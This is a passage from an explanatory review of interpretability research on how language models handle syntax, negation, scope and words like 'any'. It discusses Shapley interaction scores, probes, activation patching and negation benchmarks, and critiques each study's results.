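The two Shapley indices get a perfect result with either kind of real string. To see why, suppose the output is 1 for a well-formed string and 0 for any other, and take a string that starts with "aa". If the replacement string starts with "bb", keeping both symbols or neither gives a well-formed string, while keeping only one gives an ill-formed string, so the interaction is $1-0-0+1=2$. If the replacement starts with "bc", the interaction is $1-0-0+0=1$, and if it starts with "ab", it is $1-0-1+0=0$.

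The same network has an interaction of 2, 1 or 0 for the same two symbols, depending on what replaces them. The average is still positive, and every other pair scores exactly zero because the later symbols don't affect the output. The true pair therefore scores highest with either kind of replacement, though its score differs. Group ablation doesn't guarantee this ranking. It doesn't subtract the symbols' separate effects, so the first symbol can get a large score when paired with a later symbol that does nothing.

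With zero vectors as the baseline, no method is reliable, even on a rule this simple. The plain Hessian, which needs no baseline, had the best score without real replacement symbols, 0.93, but its score fell to 0.413 on the next language.

### Nested brackets

The second language, Dyck-2, consists of properly nested round and square brackets, up to 20 in a string and four levels deep. Matching a bracket with its partner means skipping over everything between them. This makes Dyck-2 closer to English syntax, where related words can also be far apart, and makes the choice of baseline even more important.

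| Method | Zero vectors | Swapped types | Sampled one by one | Sampled from one string | Observational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.822 | 0.938 | 0.956 |
| SII | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.876 | 0.923 | 0.989 |
| STII | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.881 | 0.952 | 0.991 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 | – | – | – |

"Swapped types" means replacing each round bracket with a square one facing the same way, and vice versa. This swap improves the SII from little better than chance to perfect, without changing the network or the formula.

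This is because swapping changes a bracket's type but not whether it opens or closes, so a partly swapped string is well-formed exactly when the two brackets in every pair still have the same type. In "([])", if the inner brackets are both original or both swapped, the string is well-formed when the outer brackets are also both original or both swapped, and ill-formed when only one of them is swapped. The interaction between the outer brackets is then 2. If only one inner bracket is swapped, the string is ill-formed whatever the outer brackets are, and the interaction is 0. The SII averages these to 4/3. For two brackets that don't match, such as "(" and "[", the interaction is +1 in some contexts and −1 in others, and the average is only 1/3. Each bracket therefore has its highest score with its true partner.

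The perfect result also suggests that the network wasn't just counting brackets. In "()()", a network that only counted would give the first opening bracket the same interaction score with both closing brackets, so its true partner wouldn't reliably rank first.

When zero vectors replace the removed brackets, training constrains almost none of the values in this calculation. A string of 20 brackets has 1,048,576 versions, one for each choice of which brackets to remove, and only the intact string resembles anything in the training data. A network can follow the rule perfectly on intact strings and still give any output on the other versions.

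A researcher must already know the rule to think of swapping bracket types. The observational sampler has a milder form of this problem. It chooses replacements that fit the remaining brackets, so some of the agreement may come from information about the language in the sampler, as in the earlier example where a sampler created an interaction. Taking all the replacements from one string in the training data, regardless of what remains, avoids this and still gives the SII an ARR of 0.923.

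No baseline was best for every language. On palindromes, whose second half mirrors the first, the SII had an ARR of 0.933 with a baseline that replaced each symbol but kept the string a palindrome, and 1.000 with a baseline sampled from well-formed strings. Integrated Hessians scored at most 0.693 on palindromes.

Group ablation's perfect score with swapped brackets is puzzling. The published formula subtracts the output without the pair from the output for the full string. Swapping both members of a matching pair leaves the string well-formed, so the difference should be zero, while swapping any other two brackets should produce a large drop. The formula would therefore rank the true partner last in every row. The perfect ARR suggests that the ranking for this method put the smallest drop first. The ranking order matters because group ablation also produced the best result in English.

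### The step to English

For English, Jumelet and Zuidema used RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, fine-tuned on the CoLA dataset to judge whether a sentence is acceptable. The unacceptable sentences contain errors of syntax, meaning or word form. To judge them well, a model needs a good grasp of grammar, but this one wasn't perfect, so we can be less sure which rules it followed.

They used a dependency parse from the program spaCy in place of a known rule. The parse links each word to its parent, the word it depends on. For every word except the main word of the sentence, which has no parent, the ARR measures how highly the parent ranks among the word's possible partners. They kept only sentences of at most 14 tokens in which the tokenizer hadn't split any word, about 60 percent of the validation set.

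| Replacement | Group ablation | SII | STII | Integrated Hessians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vectors | 0.702 | 0.746 | 0.741 | 0.577 |
| Padding token | 0.757 | 0.668 | 0.708 | 0.516 |
| Sampled one by one | 0.518 | 0.714 | 0.704 | – |
| Sampled from one text | 0.491 | 0.696 | 0.658 | – |

Most of these results are well above chance, but none is close to 1. Group ablation with a padding token does best, at 0.757, but it measures total effects rather than interactions. If a word is important to the sentence, removing it together with any other word causes a big drop. Grammatical parents are often important words, especially verbs, so they might rank highly even in a model that only adds up the effects of individual words.

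Group ablation got an ARR of 0.93 on "I mixed the sugar into the butter", where "mixed" is the parent of "I", "sugar" and "into". A purely additive model, which has no interactions, could still get 0.83 on this sentence if larger drops rank higher, as in the published formula. It would do so if removing "mixed" caused the largest drop, followed by "sugar", "butter", "into", "I" and the two articles. If smaller drops ranked higher, the same model would get only 0.17, and a high ARR would be evidence of interaction. The bracket results suggest that smaller drops rank higher, which contradicts the formula, so it isn't clear how much 0.757 shows. The SII's 0.746 with zero vectors is better evidence, because the SII removes separate effects and would give every pair a score of zero in a purely additive model.

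There's a simpler explanation for both results. Words that depend on each other are often next to each other, so a method could do well by giving high scores to neighbours. Jumelet and Zuidema compared their results with chance but did not report a nearest-word baseline. For the sentence about butter, ranking each word's nearest neighbours highest and counting ties as half gives an ARR of 0.72. This rule does badly on "into", whose parent is three words away, but well on "I" and both instances of "the". One sentence can't represent a whole dataset, and group ablation did much better than 0.72 on this one. Still, a rule that uses no grammar comes close to the best average in the table, so the chance level of 0.5 is probably the wrong baseline.

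Longer sentences tended to have lower scores, with a rank correlation of −0.38 between length and ARR for group ablation with padding. Jumelet and Zuidema weren't surprised, since the parent has more competitors in a longer sentence. But random scores give an ARR of about 0.5 at any length, so the number of competitors can't be the whole explanation. The greater distance between words and their parents might also contribute.

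They also checked whether the model judged sentences with a high ARR to be more acceptable. The rank correlation was 0.14, which accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in ranks. They concluded that the structure they had extracted only partly drives the model's understanding of sentences. Even that claim seems too strong for such a weak correlation, though a model could also use the right structure to recognise that a sentence is bad.

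None of this tests negation directly, and a parse isn't always the right standard for negation. In "this movie was not bad", spaCy's English scheme treats "was" as the main word and attaches both "not" and "bad" to it. A model that combined "not" with "bad" more strongly than with "was" would therefore score lower on the row for "not" than it would under schemes that attach "not" to "bad".

### The attribution generalisation problem

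Jumelet and Zuidema note that a method's success on a small, controlled task may not carry over to a large model of real language. They give two possible explanations for their own results. The methods may have stopped being faithful when applied to English instead of brackets, or they may have stayed faithful and RoBERTa may use dependency structure less than expected.

The headline drop from 1.000 to 0.757 doesn't help to choose between these, because the two baselines that worked best on brackets weren't part of the English test. Swapping bracket types has no obvious counterpart in English, and Jumelet and Zuidema left observational sampling for later work. The three baselines they used in both tests give a better comparison. With the SII, scores went from 0.555 on brackets to 0.746 on English for zero vectors, from 0.876 to 0.714 for symbols sampled one by one, and from 0.923 to 0.696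 for symbols from a single string or text.

The worst baseline for brackets was the best for English, and vice versa. The same reversal occurs with the STII and with group ablation. If RoBERTa just used less dependency structure, all the scores would probably fall and the baselines would keep roughly the same order. So the reversal favours the first reading, at least for the choice of baseline. Jumelet and Zuidema suggest that the zero vector may be a more neutral value for RoBERTa than it was for the LSTM.

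Both readings could be partly right. A third possibility, which Jumelet and Zuidema also mention, is that the scores describe the model well but parents are the wrong words to look for, since other relations between words are likely to play a role. Fine-tuning RoBERTa itself on the bracket language, with corrupted strings such as "([)]" that counting can't catch, may help narrow down the explanation. This would test the large model on a known rule, so a failure would have to come from the method or the baseline.

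No baseline is guaranteed to give a reliable interaction score for negation. A researcher who finds that "not" and "bad" interact strongly should repeat the calculation with other baselines, and trust the result more if the interaction remains strong.

### Neighbours and grammatical partners

Other researchers did compare word-pair scores with a neighbour rule. Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues (2021), in *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence*, asked how much one word helps a model to predict another. They masked a word $w_i$, recorded the probability that the model gave to it, then masked a second word $w_j$ as well and compared:

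$$\text{CPMI}(w_i;w_j)=\log\frac{p(w_i\mid\text{the rest})}{p(w_i\mid\text{the rest without }w_j)}.$$

This score is effectively a pairwise interaction. If the model's probabilities are consistent, it equals the log-probability of the two words together minus the sum of their separate log-probabilities, all conditioned on the rest of the sentence. The output being explained is the probability of the words themselves, not a classification of the sentence as, for example, praise or complaint.

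They then linked the words of each sentence into the tree with the highest total score and counted how many links matched the true parse, ignoring direction. The table gives some results for 1,700 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. Its last column shows what share of the true links between non-adjacent words each method found.

| Method | All links | Non-adjacent links |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.22 | 0.10 |
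| Linking each word to the next | 0.49 | 0 |
| BERT (base) | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| DistilBERT | 0.48 | 0.24 |

DistilBERT's interaction scores recover grammar much better than random scores do, but slightly less well than a rule that links each word to the next. In nine other languages, BERT's results against the same rule were mixed. It did a little better than the rule in German, French and Spanish and clearly worse in Korean and Turkish.

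The last column shows that the models find more than just neighbours. They recovered more than twice as many distant links as random scores did, but still missed about three-quarters of them. The same breakdown for the ARR would be useful, since proximity could not easily explain a high ranking for distant parents.

Hoover and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about interpreting a low score. One of their networks, which was trained partly to reconstruct the treebank's parses, scored 0.45, while the same network without this training scored 0.44. So training a model on syntax can have little effect on its word-pair scores. They also tried predicting each word's part of speech instead of the word itself, in case vocabulary details were hiding the grammar, but the agreement didn't improve.

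Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, had somewhat better results from BERT by measuring how far its internal vector for a masked word moved when they masked a second word. Trees built from these distances matched 41.7 percent of the true links, direction included, compared with 35.0 percent for a rule that always takes the next word as the parent. For sentences of up to ten words, the figures were 58.6 and 49.5 percent. BERT's advantage depended on the measure, because when they used the change in the word's probability instead, they matched 34.1 percent on the first set of sentences, slightly worse than the next-word rule.

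Wu and colleagues concluded that the relations BERT had learned were mostly simple and local, but proximity can't explain one of their examples. In "social media transitions on Capitol Hill", "media" and "on" are both next to "transitions", but "media" is more closely connected to it in the parse, and the effect between "media" and "transitions" was far stronger. Comparing pairs of words that are equally far apart is a good way to remove the effect of distance, and it also works on a larger scale.

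### Comparing pairs at the same distance

Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, tested whether interactions follow syntax in an LSTM that predicts the next word. They measured syntactic distance by counting the links between two words in the parse. In "Socrates asked the student trick questions", the word "trick" is one link from "questions", two from "asked" and three from "student". Both "student" and "questions" are next to "trick", but if interactions follow syntax, "trick" should interact more with "questions".

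Their score uses contextual decomposition to find the part of the LSTM's state that comes from each word, $h_A$ and $h_B$, and the part that comes from the two together, $h_{AB}$:

$$\frac{\lVert h_{AB}-h_A-h_B\rVert}{\lVert h_{AB}\rVert}.$$

The double bars mean the length of a vector. Words that were close together in the sentence had high scores. But among pairs the same distance apart in the sentence, scores also tended to fall as syntactic distance grew. This held for both content words, such as nouns and adjectives, and function words, such as articles and prepositions, and it was clearest for pairs further apart.

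Their other experiments found that familiarity, as well as grammar, raises the score. They trained LSTMs on artificial sequences in which one symbol predicts another later on, as "either" predicts "or". When the symbols in between formed a familiar sequence, the LSTMs learned the long-distance rule faster, but they also tied the first symbol closely to that sequence and did poorly when an unfamiliar one replaced it. So a high score can mean that a model has seen a stretch of text many times. For negation, controlling for distance therefore doesn't solve the old problem of distinguishing an operation from a stored phrase.

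Singhvi, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*, repeated the comparison with GPT-2 and BERT. They used a score based on the STII and controlled for the distance between the two words and the distance from the pair to the word the model is predicting. The average score fell steadily as either distance grew. They take this to mean that both models treat distant context more like a bag of words, adding up effects with little regard for structure.

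They then sorted the pairs into groups in which both distances were the same, and correlated the scores with syntactic distance inside each group. A negative correlation means that words closer together in the parse interact more. GPT-2's correlations were negative in every group with a statistically significant result, ranging from −0.05 to −0.09. BERT's ranged from −0.09 to +0.04, and half of them were positive.

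GPT-2's correlation is consistent but weak, although Singhvi and colleagues call it strong. The correlation is −0.09, so syntactic distance accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in ranks. With enough pairs of words, even a correlation this small can be statistically significant. The result is evidence that syntax makes a small difference to GPT-2's interactions after controlling for the distance between words in the sentence, but these correlations would be of little use for predicting the score of any particular pair.

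The contrast between the models is also less secure than it looks, because earlier versions of the project found the opposite. *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, the 2024 version, reported that the correlations were negative in both models and stronger in BERT, and Singhvi and colleagues concluded that masked models rely more on syntax. *Shapley Interactions for Complex Feature Attribution*, an earlier abstract, drew the same conclusion. The later experiments cut sentences at 20 tokens instead of the 50 used in 2024, which may or may not explain the change. The 2025 finding agrees with what Saphra and Lopez found for LSTMs, which also predict the next word. But the conclusion about BERT changed so much between versions that it would be unwise to base a theory of masked models on it.

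The results for idioms are clearer. In the 2025 version, both models had higher interaction scores for words within the same multiword expression than for other pairs at the same distances. The researchers also compared strong expressions, in which neither word keeps its usual meaning ("close call"), with weak ones, which are common combinations that keep their literal meaning ("near miss"). Strong expressions had higher scores, so frequent co-occurrence alone doesn't explain the effect.

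A similar comparison might help with "not bad". If a model has stored "not bad" as a phrase with its own meaning, that phrase should score higher than a less common one such as "not sloppy", even after allowing for how negative each adjective is. If the model applies a general negation operation, both scores should fall on the same line when plotted against how negative the adjective is.

Negative affixes may need a separate comparison. In the 2024 version, pieces of the same word interacted less than neighbouring tokens did on average, in English, German and Turkish. Singhvi and colleagues suggest that one piece of a word is easy to guess from the others, so removing it loses little information. If so, "un" and "able" could have a low interaction score even in a model that handles "unable" correctly.

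### Why these scores can't show reversal

The scores from GPT-2 and BERT also don't show which way a negation shifts the output. Each score is the length of a vector of interactions divided by the length of the original output, so it has no sign. Suppose a model has only two outputs, the probabilities of a positive and a negative next word. If "not" and "good" have interactions of −0.4 and +0.4 on these outputs, and "not" and "bad" have +0.4 and −0.4, both vectors have a length of 0.57. An intensifier such as "very" could easily have the same score with "bad" as "not" does, while pushing the probabilities in the opposite direction.

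Simply putting the signs back on the lengths doesn't work either, because an interaction has no overall direction until someone chooses which outputs to compare. Probabilities always add up to 1, so the interactions across all outputs add up to zero, and an increase for some words has to come with a decrease for others.

As with the classifiers earlier, a model that only adds up logits can show interactions once the logits are converted to probabilities. Dividing by the length of the probability vector also makes the score depend on how confident the model is. The length is 1 when the model is certain of the next word and 0.1 when it divides its probability equally among 100 words, so an interaction of the same absolute size gets a score ten times as high in the second case. Controlling for distance doesn't remove this effect, because pairs at the same distance can come before predictions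 of very different difficulty.

A high score still means that the effects on the probabilities aren't additive. For negation, one could repeat the experiment on a single contrast, such as the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "terrible", keeping the sign and applying the slope test to many adjectives.

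## Scope and words such as "any"

A word can be close to "not" and still lie outside its scope. In "The film that was not advertised was good", "not" applies only to "advertised", so the sentence praises the film. "The film that was advertised was not good" contains the same eight words but criticises the film.

Scope also determines where certain words can occur. "Nobody saw anything" is fine, while "Somebody saw anything" is odd. "Anything" is a negative polarity item, a word that is acceptable only in certain environments. The word or construction that makes it acceptable, here "nobody", is its licensor. The polarity item has to be inside the licensor's scope, which is why "Anything was seen by nobody" is odd even though it contains "nobody".

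### An interaction test for scope

In a model that handles scope correctly, "not" and "good" should interact strongly when "not" applies to "good", and hardly at all when it applies to "advertised". One can test this on complete sentences by replacing "good" with a neutral adjective, such as "Danish". The table gives invented outputs for a sentiment classifier.

| Sentence | "good" | "Danish" |
|---|---|---|
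| The film that was advertised was ... | 2 | 0 |
| The film that was advertised was not ... | −1 | −0.5 |
| The film that was not advertised was ... | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The interaction is the amount by which "not" changes the effect of "good". It is $(-1+0.5)-(2-0)=-2.5$ when "not" applies to "good", and $(1.5+0.5)-(2-0)=0$ when "not" applies to "advertised". The second value is zero because this classifier rates an unadvertised film 0.5 lower whichever adjective follows.

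This test works only if the rest of the sentence stays in place. The Harsanyi dividend for "not" and "good" is the same for both sentences, because it leaves out all the other words and reduces each sentence to "not good". Any effect of scope has to be in the dividends of larger groups, which include words like "that" and "was". Shapley indices average over contexts, many of which also lack the words that mark the relative clause, so comparing four complete sentences is a better test.

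Distance is a confound here, since "not" is next to "good" in one sentence and three words before it in the other. A possible control is "The advertised film was not in fact good". "Not" is the fifth word and "good" is the eighth, as in "The film that was not advertised was good", but in the control "not" applies to "good". If scope matters, "not" and "good" should also have a strong negative interaction in the control. If only distance matters, their interaction should be about as weak as in the sentence about the unadvertised film.

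No published study appears to have run this test. Singhvi and colleagues held the distance between words fixed, but their scores have no sign and cover word pairs of every kind. Jumelet and Zuidema tested whether words interact with their parents in a parse, which is a different relation from scope.

### Looking for scope directly

Attention provides some earlier evidence. Zhao and Bethard (2020), in *How does BERT’s attention change when you fine-tune?*, looked for attention heads that carry information from a negation cue to the words in its scope. According to the survey *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), several BERT heads did this before any training on scope. They also beat a baseline that always picks the word a fixed distance away, so proximity alone doesn't explain the result.

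After fine-tuning on a scope task, the average attention head became more sensitive to scope in every version of the model. But only the smaller "base" versions improved relative to a control task, so Zhao and Bethard found evidence of a shallow encoding of negation only in those. Attention also shows where information can flow, but a model may not use that information.

A more direct approach is to ask a model to identify the scope. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) gave two models ten worked examples, without instructions, followed by a new sentence from a corpus of reviews with the negation cue marked. They asked for the scope in four formats and compared the answers with simple heuristics.

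| Answer format | GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | Qwen3 (4 billion) | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write out the scope | 56.9% | 76.0% | 55.7% |
| Put brackets around it | 22.6% | 69.8% | 55.7% |
| Give its last word | 24.5% | 32.6% | 56.9% |
| Label each token 0 or 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 55.7% |

Qwen3 clearly beat the heuristic in two formats, so it had learned something about scope. Its failures in the other formats don't prove otherwise. A model that can write out a whole scope has already found its last word, so the 32.6 percent probably reflects trouble working out the task from examples. The sentences were also fairly easy, since the scope always came after the cue, unlike in "Ten years is nothing".

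Yanaka and Yamamoto then extracted a vector from the model's internal states on prompts with examples and inserted it into prompts without any. On items the models had got right with examples, GPT-J with the vector inserted found the cue about 90 percent of the time and Qwen3 about 80 percent, but they found the scope between 0 and 50 percent of the time. Scope answers are usually longer than cues, which could explain part of the gap but not all of it, because the effect in GPT-J was also minimal when the answer was just the last word.

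### What "nobody", "few" and "if" have in common

Polarity items also occur in sentences that deny nothing, such as "If you see any film, you get a discount". The usual explanation is that "nobody", "few" and "if" all permit the same kind of inference. Comedies are a subset of films, so if nobody saw a film, then nobody saw a comedy. An environment $f$ is downward monotone if it always allows this step from a general term $B$ to a more specific term $A$:

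$$\text{if } A\subseteq B,\ \text{ then } f(B)\Rightarrow f(A).$$

"Few people saw a film" likewise implies "Few people saw a comedy". If seeing a film gets you a discount, so does seeing a comedy. "Somebody saw a film" doesn't imply "Somebody saw a comedy", though the second implies the first. "Any" is acceptable after "nobody", "few" and "if", and odd after "somebody".

People's intuitions fit this account. *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing* (Jumelet, Denić and colleagues, 2021) describes psychological studies in which people's judgments of the inference's plausibility predicted how acceptable they found the polarity item.

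The account has exceptions, though. "Only Tom saw a film" doesn't imply "Only Tom saw a comedy", because Tom may have seen a thriller, yet "Only Tom saw anything" is acceptable. This case fits the account if the inference only has to hold when Tom did see a comedy. Questions are another difficulty. Warstadt, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating BERT's Knowledge of Language*, note that linguists haven't agreed on a property that all licensing environments share.

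Placing "any" correctly tests whether a model groups the right words together and respects their scope. It doesn't require the model to reverse a meaning, since "if" also allows "any" without reversing the meaning.

### Eight versions of a sentence

Warstadt and colleagues generated 136,000 sentences in nine kinds of environment. Nearly all came in sets of eight, which varied whether the sentence had a licensor, whether it had a polarity item, and whether that item was in the scope position. In "Those boys wonder whether the doctors ever went to an art gallery", for example, they replaced "whether" with "that", replaced "ever" with "often", or put "ever" before "wonder".

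They tested BERT on these sentences in five ways:

- They fine-tuned it to classify single sentences as acceptable or not.
- They checked whether it classified both sentences of a minimal pair correctly.
- They checked only whether it gave the acceptable sentence the higher score.
- They used the original BERT to fill in the one word that differed.
- They trained simple classifiers to detect the licensor, the polarity item and the scope relation from BERT's vectors.

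The results depended heavily on the method. BERT was nearly perfect when it only had to score the acceptable sentence higher than the unacceptable one. It did worse when it had to classify both sentences correctly, especially on pairs that differed in the licensor or in scope. The simple classifiers detected licensors almost perfectly but were inconsistent on scope. Even a model that ignored word order could detect licensors, so that result is weak evidence of grammatical knowledge.

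The evidence on scope is weaker than the near-perfect scores suggest. Filling in a word was the only method that required no extra training, and it couldn't test scope because the scope pairs differ in word order. In the example above, "ever" also comes before "whether" when it is out of scope, so a model could rely on which word comes first. BERT was also tested on an outside set of 104 sentences, some of which had a polarity item after the licensor but out of its scope. It did better on this set when trained on general acceptability judgments than when trained on the generated sentences, as one would expect if it had learned a shortcut from the generated sentences.

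A harder pair is "No film that the critics saw has ever won a prize", which is acceptable, and "The film that no critics saw has ever won a prize", which isn't. Both sentences contain the same words, with "no" before "ever", but "no" is closer to "ever" in the unacceptable one, so a model that relied on proximity would choose the wrong sentence.

Sets of eight are exactly what an interaction test needs. For the four versions in the scope position, with the model's acceptability score as the output, the interaction is

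$$I_{\text{in}}=v(\text{whether, ever})-v(\text{whether, often})-v(\text{that, ever})+v(\text{that, often}).$$

The other four versions give $I_{\text{out}}$. A model that follows the grammar should have a clearly positive $I_{\text{in}}$ and an $I_{\text{out}}$ near zero. Warstadt and colleagues reported accuracies instead, but anyone could compute these scores from their sentences.

### Monotonicity in a small network

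Jumelet and colleagues asked whether language models represent monotonicity itself. They trained five LSTMs on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia text, then trained a linear classifier, or probe, on each network's internal state just before a polarity item. The probe distinguished downward monotone environments from others with 97 percent accuracy. To see whether the environments shared something, they also trained the probe on eight of the nine kinds of environment and tested it on the ninth.

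They then tested whether the LSTMs gave polarity items a higher probability in the correct sentence of each pair. Finally, they trained new LSTMs on text with polarity items removed from only one kind of environment. The table gives some of the results, where chance is 50 percent.

| Environment | Probe, environment left out | LSTM, full text | LSTM, polarity items removed there |
|---|---|---|---|
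| "No" before a noun | 97% | 93% | 89% |
| "Not" | 91% | 82% | 69% |
| "Only" | 94% | 84% | 74% |
| "If" | 81% | 80% | 65% |
| Yes-or-no questions | 80% | 72% | 68% |
| Superlatives | 66% | 76% | 72% |

The LSTMs in the last column had seen "if" and "any" but almost never "any" after "if", yet they still favoured "any" there 65 percent of the time. Memorised combinations alone can't explain this, but the 15-point drop suggests that they helped.

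The probe still reached 95 percent after Jumelet and colleagues removed every sentence with a polarity item from the training text, so it was not just detecting that a polarity item was likely to come next. They also compared the probe's weights with those the original LSTMs used to predict each of 50,000 words. When they ranked the words by similarity to the probe, 11 polarity items had a median rank of 9 (the best possible is 6).

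These results are good evidence that the LSTMs grouped licensing environments together. They don't show that the LSTMs could draw the inferences that define monotonicity, and Jumelet and colleagues say the networks may rely on some other property these environments share. The similarity in weights is also only correlational evidence, since no one changed the monotonicity signal to see whether the predictions changed.

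### Licensing in larger models

Recent models rarely fail on English polarity items. *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 multilingual models with up to 70 billion parameters on 12,866 new minimal pairs in 33 languages, mostly made from real sentences. All 12 models scored above 98 percent on English, and the average over all languages was 92 percent. A simple model that predicts each word from the previous four got 62 percent of the English pairs right. Across languages, the 12 models averaged 94.5 percent on the pairs that this simple model got right and 87.7 percent on the rest. This gap was smaller in larger models, so they seem to depend less on short familiar phrases.

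These pairs don't test scope, because each incorrect sentence lacks the licensor, as in "She drinks milk anymore". A model could pass by only checking whether the sentence contains a negation.

Tang (2026), in *Mandarin Wh-Indefinites Follow Nonveridicality in Multilingual LLMs, Unlike English any*, used what amounts to an interaction score. If $\ell$ is the log-probability of the whole sentence, the score for negation and "anything" is

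$$\big[\ell(\text{didn't buy anything})-\ell(\text{didn't buy those things})\big]-\big[\ell(\text{bought anything})-\ell(\text{bought those things})\big].$$

Tang computed the pairwise interaction, with real words as the baseline, for 20 contexts and divided each score by the one for negation. In the 11 models that passed a preliminary check, the average for "any" was 0.35 under "only", 0.54 under "the first to" and 0.25 under "regret". Three language models used as raters rated "any" nearly as acceptable in these contexts as under negation. So a model can assign a higher probability to the correct sentence even when the interaction between "only" and "any" is much weaker than the one between "not" and "any".

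Adverbs such as "perhaps" had almost no effect on English "any" but licensed the Mandarin word for "something", as linguists predict. The models therefore had not simply applied the English rule to Mandarin.

It is less clear whether English licensing has a single mechanism. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) mainly studied the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, using activation patching, which replaces an internal state with one from another sentence. In sentences where a word such as "who" stands for a missing object, the same few attention heads mattered across seven constructions. For polarity items, the important components differed between constructions. They take this as evidence against a single mechanism based on monotonicity.

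Tang found signs that models share a representation across the different expressions that license words such as "any". He computed a direction in each model's internal states from sentences with negation, questions and "if", then removed it. This weakened licensing by negation in all 11 models. In 8 of them, it also weakened licensing by "only", "the first to" and "regret", which he hadn't used to find the direction.

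The two results are compatible if different heads detect "no", "if" and "only" but write a similar signal into the residual stream. Patching would then find different heads for different licensors, but removing that signal would affect them all. One could check this by patching the heads that matter for each construction and measuring how far the model's state moves along Tang's direction.

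## How large language models compute negation

Interaction scores for small sentiment classifiers did not show whether the classifiers had learned negation as a general operation or as a collection of phrases. Researchers who study large language models mostly measure how often negation changes an answer instead, then alter the model's internal states to find out why. As Zhou and colleagues recount, Kassner and Schütze argued in 2020 that models such as BERT don't learn negation well enough from ordinary text. Gubelmann and Handschuh refined this claim in 2022 by showing that some of these models do respond to negation when they have enough context.

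### Repeating the answer

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, by a team at Seoul National University, introduces 105,048 pairs of prompts such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" The original prompts come from six existing question sets covering facts, logical puzzles and questions about images. The team negated them with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" and tested eight models on about half of the pairs.

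The team kept only the questions a model answered correctly without a negation, then checked whether its answer changed when they added one. If it did, they also checked whether the new answer was of the right type, such as another city.

| Model | Changed its answer | New answer of the right type |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.9% | 87.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 39.1% | 94.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 46.0% | 93.4% |
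| Gemma 3 12B | 47.4% | 96.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 48.0% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 52.9% | 96.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.3% | 95.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.6% | 97.8% |

Even the best model repeated its original answer more than a third of the time. Models did this more often when they were more confident in the original answer, although knowing the answer should make it easier to avoid.

Models also tend to give a default answer when a question is negated, such as "Paris" for capitals. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and question set, the model changed its answer less often when the default was itself the answer to avoid. Part of this difference may arise because the team took the most frequent answer to the negated questions as the default, and an answer that a model keeps repeating is more likely to be chosen as the default.

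### Whether the question is fair

People rarely ask what isn't the capital of Spain. Almost any answer other than "Madrid" would be true, so a listener may well assume that the speaker misspoke and answer "Madrid". The Seoul team used GPT-5.6 Luna to check that the negated prompts were grammatical and unambiguous and that they negated the whole of the original, but told it to ignore whether a prompt was natural or plausible in conversation. They report no human scores on the same prompts, so we don't know how often a sensible person would change the answer in response to the negation.

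Some of the results suggest that charitable readings don't fully explain the behaviour. One of the six sets has unfinished statements instead of questions, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not ...". Adding "association football player" makes this statement plainly false, and there is no strange question to reinterpret. Yet all eight models changed their answers less often on these statements than on the main set of factual questions. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answers on 51.0 percent of the statements and 66.3 percent of the questions, though the two sets contain different facts, so the comparison isn't clean. A charitable reader would also have no reason to repeat "Paris" more often than "Madrid" just because "Paris" is a favourite.

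The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often they misread negation in ordinary use.

### Right direction, wrong answer

Zhou and colleagues used more natural prompts, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ...", and compared only two answers, such as "dog" and "frog". They tested six base models of about 7 billion parameters, which were trained to predict text but not further trained to follow instructions. The models ranked the correct answer higher on 92 to 97 percent of affirmative prompts but only 45 to 58 percent of negated ones.

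Zhou and colleagues also measured sensitivity, the share of pairs in which negation moved the model's preference in the right direction, even if not far enough to change its answer. Suppose that "frog" leads "dog" by 6 logits when the animal is an amphibian and by 1 when it isn't. The model still wrongly answers "frog" to the negated prompt, but the pair counts toward sensitivity because the lead shrank. Sensitivity was between 95 and 98 percent.

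The training history of one model suggests that an accuracy near 50 percent is not the result of guessing. Zhou and colleagues tested OLMo 2 at many points during its training. Its accuracy on negated prompts fell steeply at first, then rose again and levelled off. Guessing would have kept accuracy near 50 percent throughout, so the model seems to have learned early on to favour the affirmative answer.

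Sensitivity can be high even if "not" doesn't act as an operator. If "not" simply made common words more likely, "dog" would gain on "frog" whichever category the prompt named. Zhou and colleagues compared their answer pairs with random pairs of tokens, which makes a chance result unlikely but doesn't test this explanation. One could test it by adding the reverse prompt, "An animal that is not a mammal is a ...". An operator should shift the model towards "frog" here, whereas a fixed preference for common words would again shift it towards "dog", giving a sensitivity of 50 percent over the two prompts.

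### From "not" to the answer

Zhou and colleagues traced how Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B compute negation. Information about "not" reaches the negated phrase in the early layers. After that, the states at the phrase differ between negated and affirmative prompts in roughly the same direction, whatever the phrase is. In a negated prompt, the state for "amphibian" may simply gain a marker that means "negated".

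The information must next reach the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. In Llama, this happens around layer 14 of 32, where switching off attention sharply reduces accuracy. To switch off heads at the final position, Zhou and colleagues allowed them to attend only to that position and to the first token, which carries no meaning and is where idle heads tend to attend. These two positions already received 64 to 80 percent of the attention on average, so the intervention is fairly gentle.

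Replacing the attention output in the middle layers with the output from the affirmative prompt also made the model switch to the wrong answer more often. The agreement between the two methods makes the result more convincing because they have different weaknesses. Replacement can introduce new information that favours "frog", whereas switching a head off can only remove information.

### Construction and suppression

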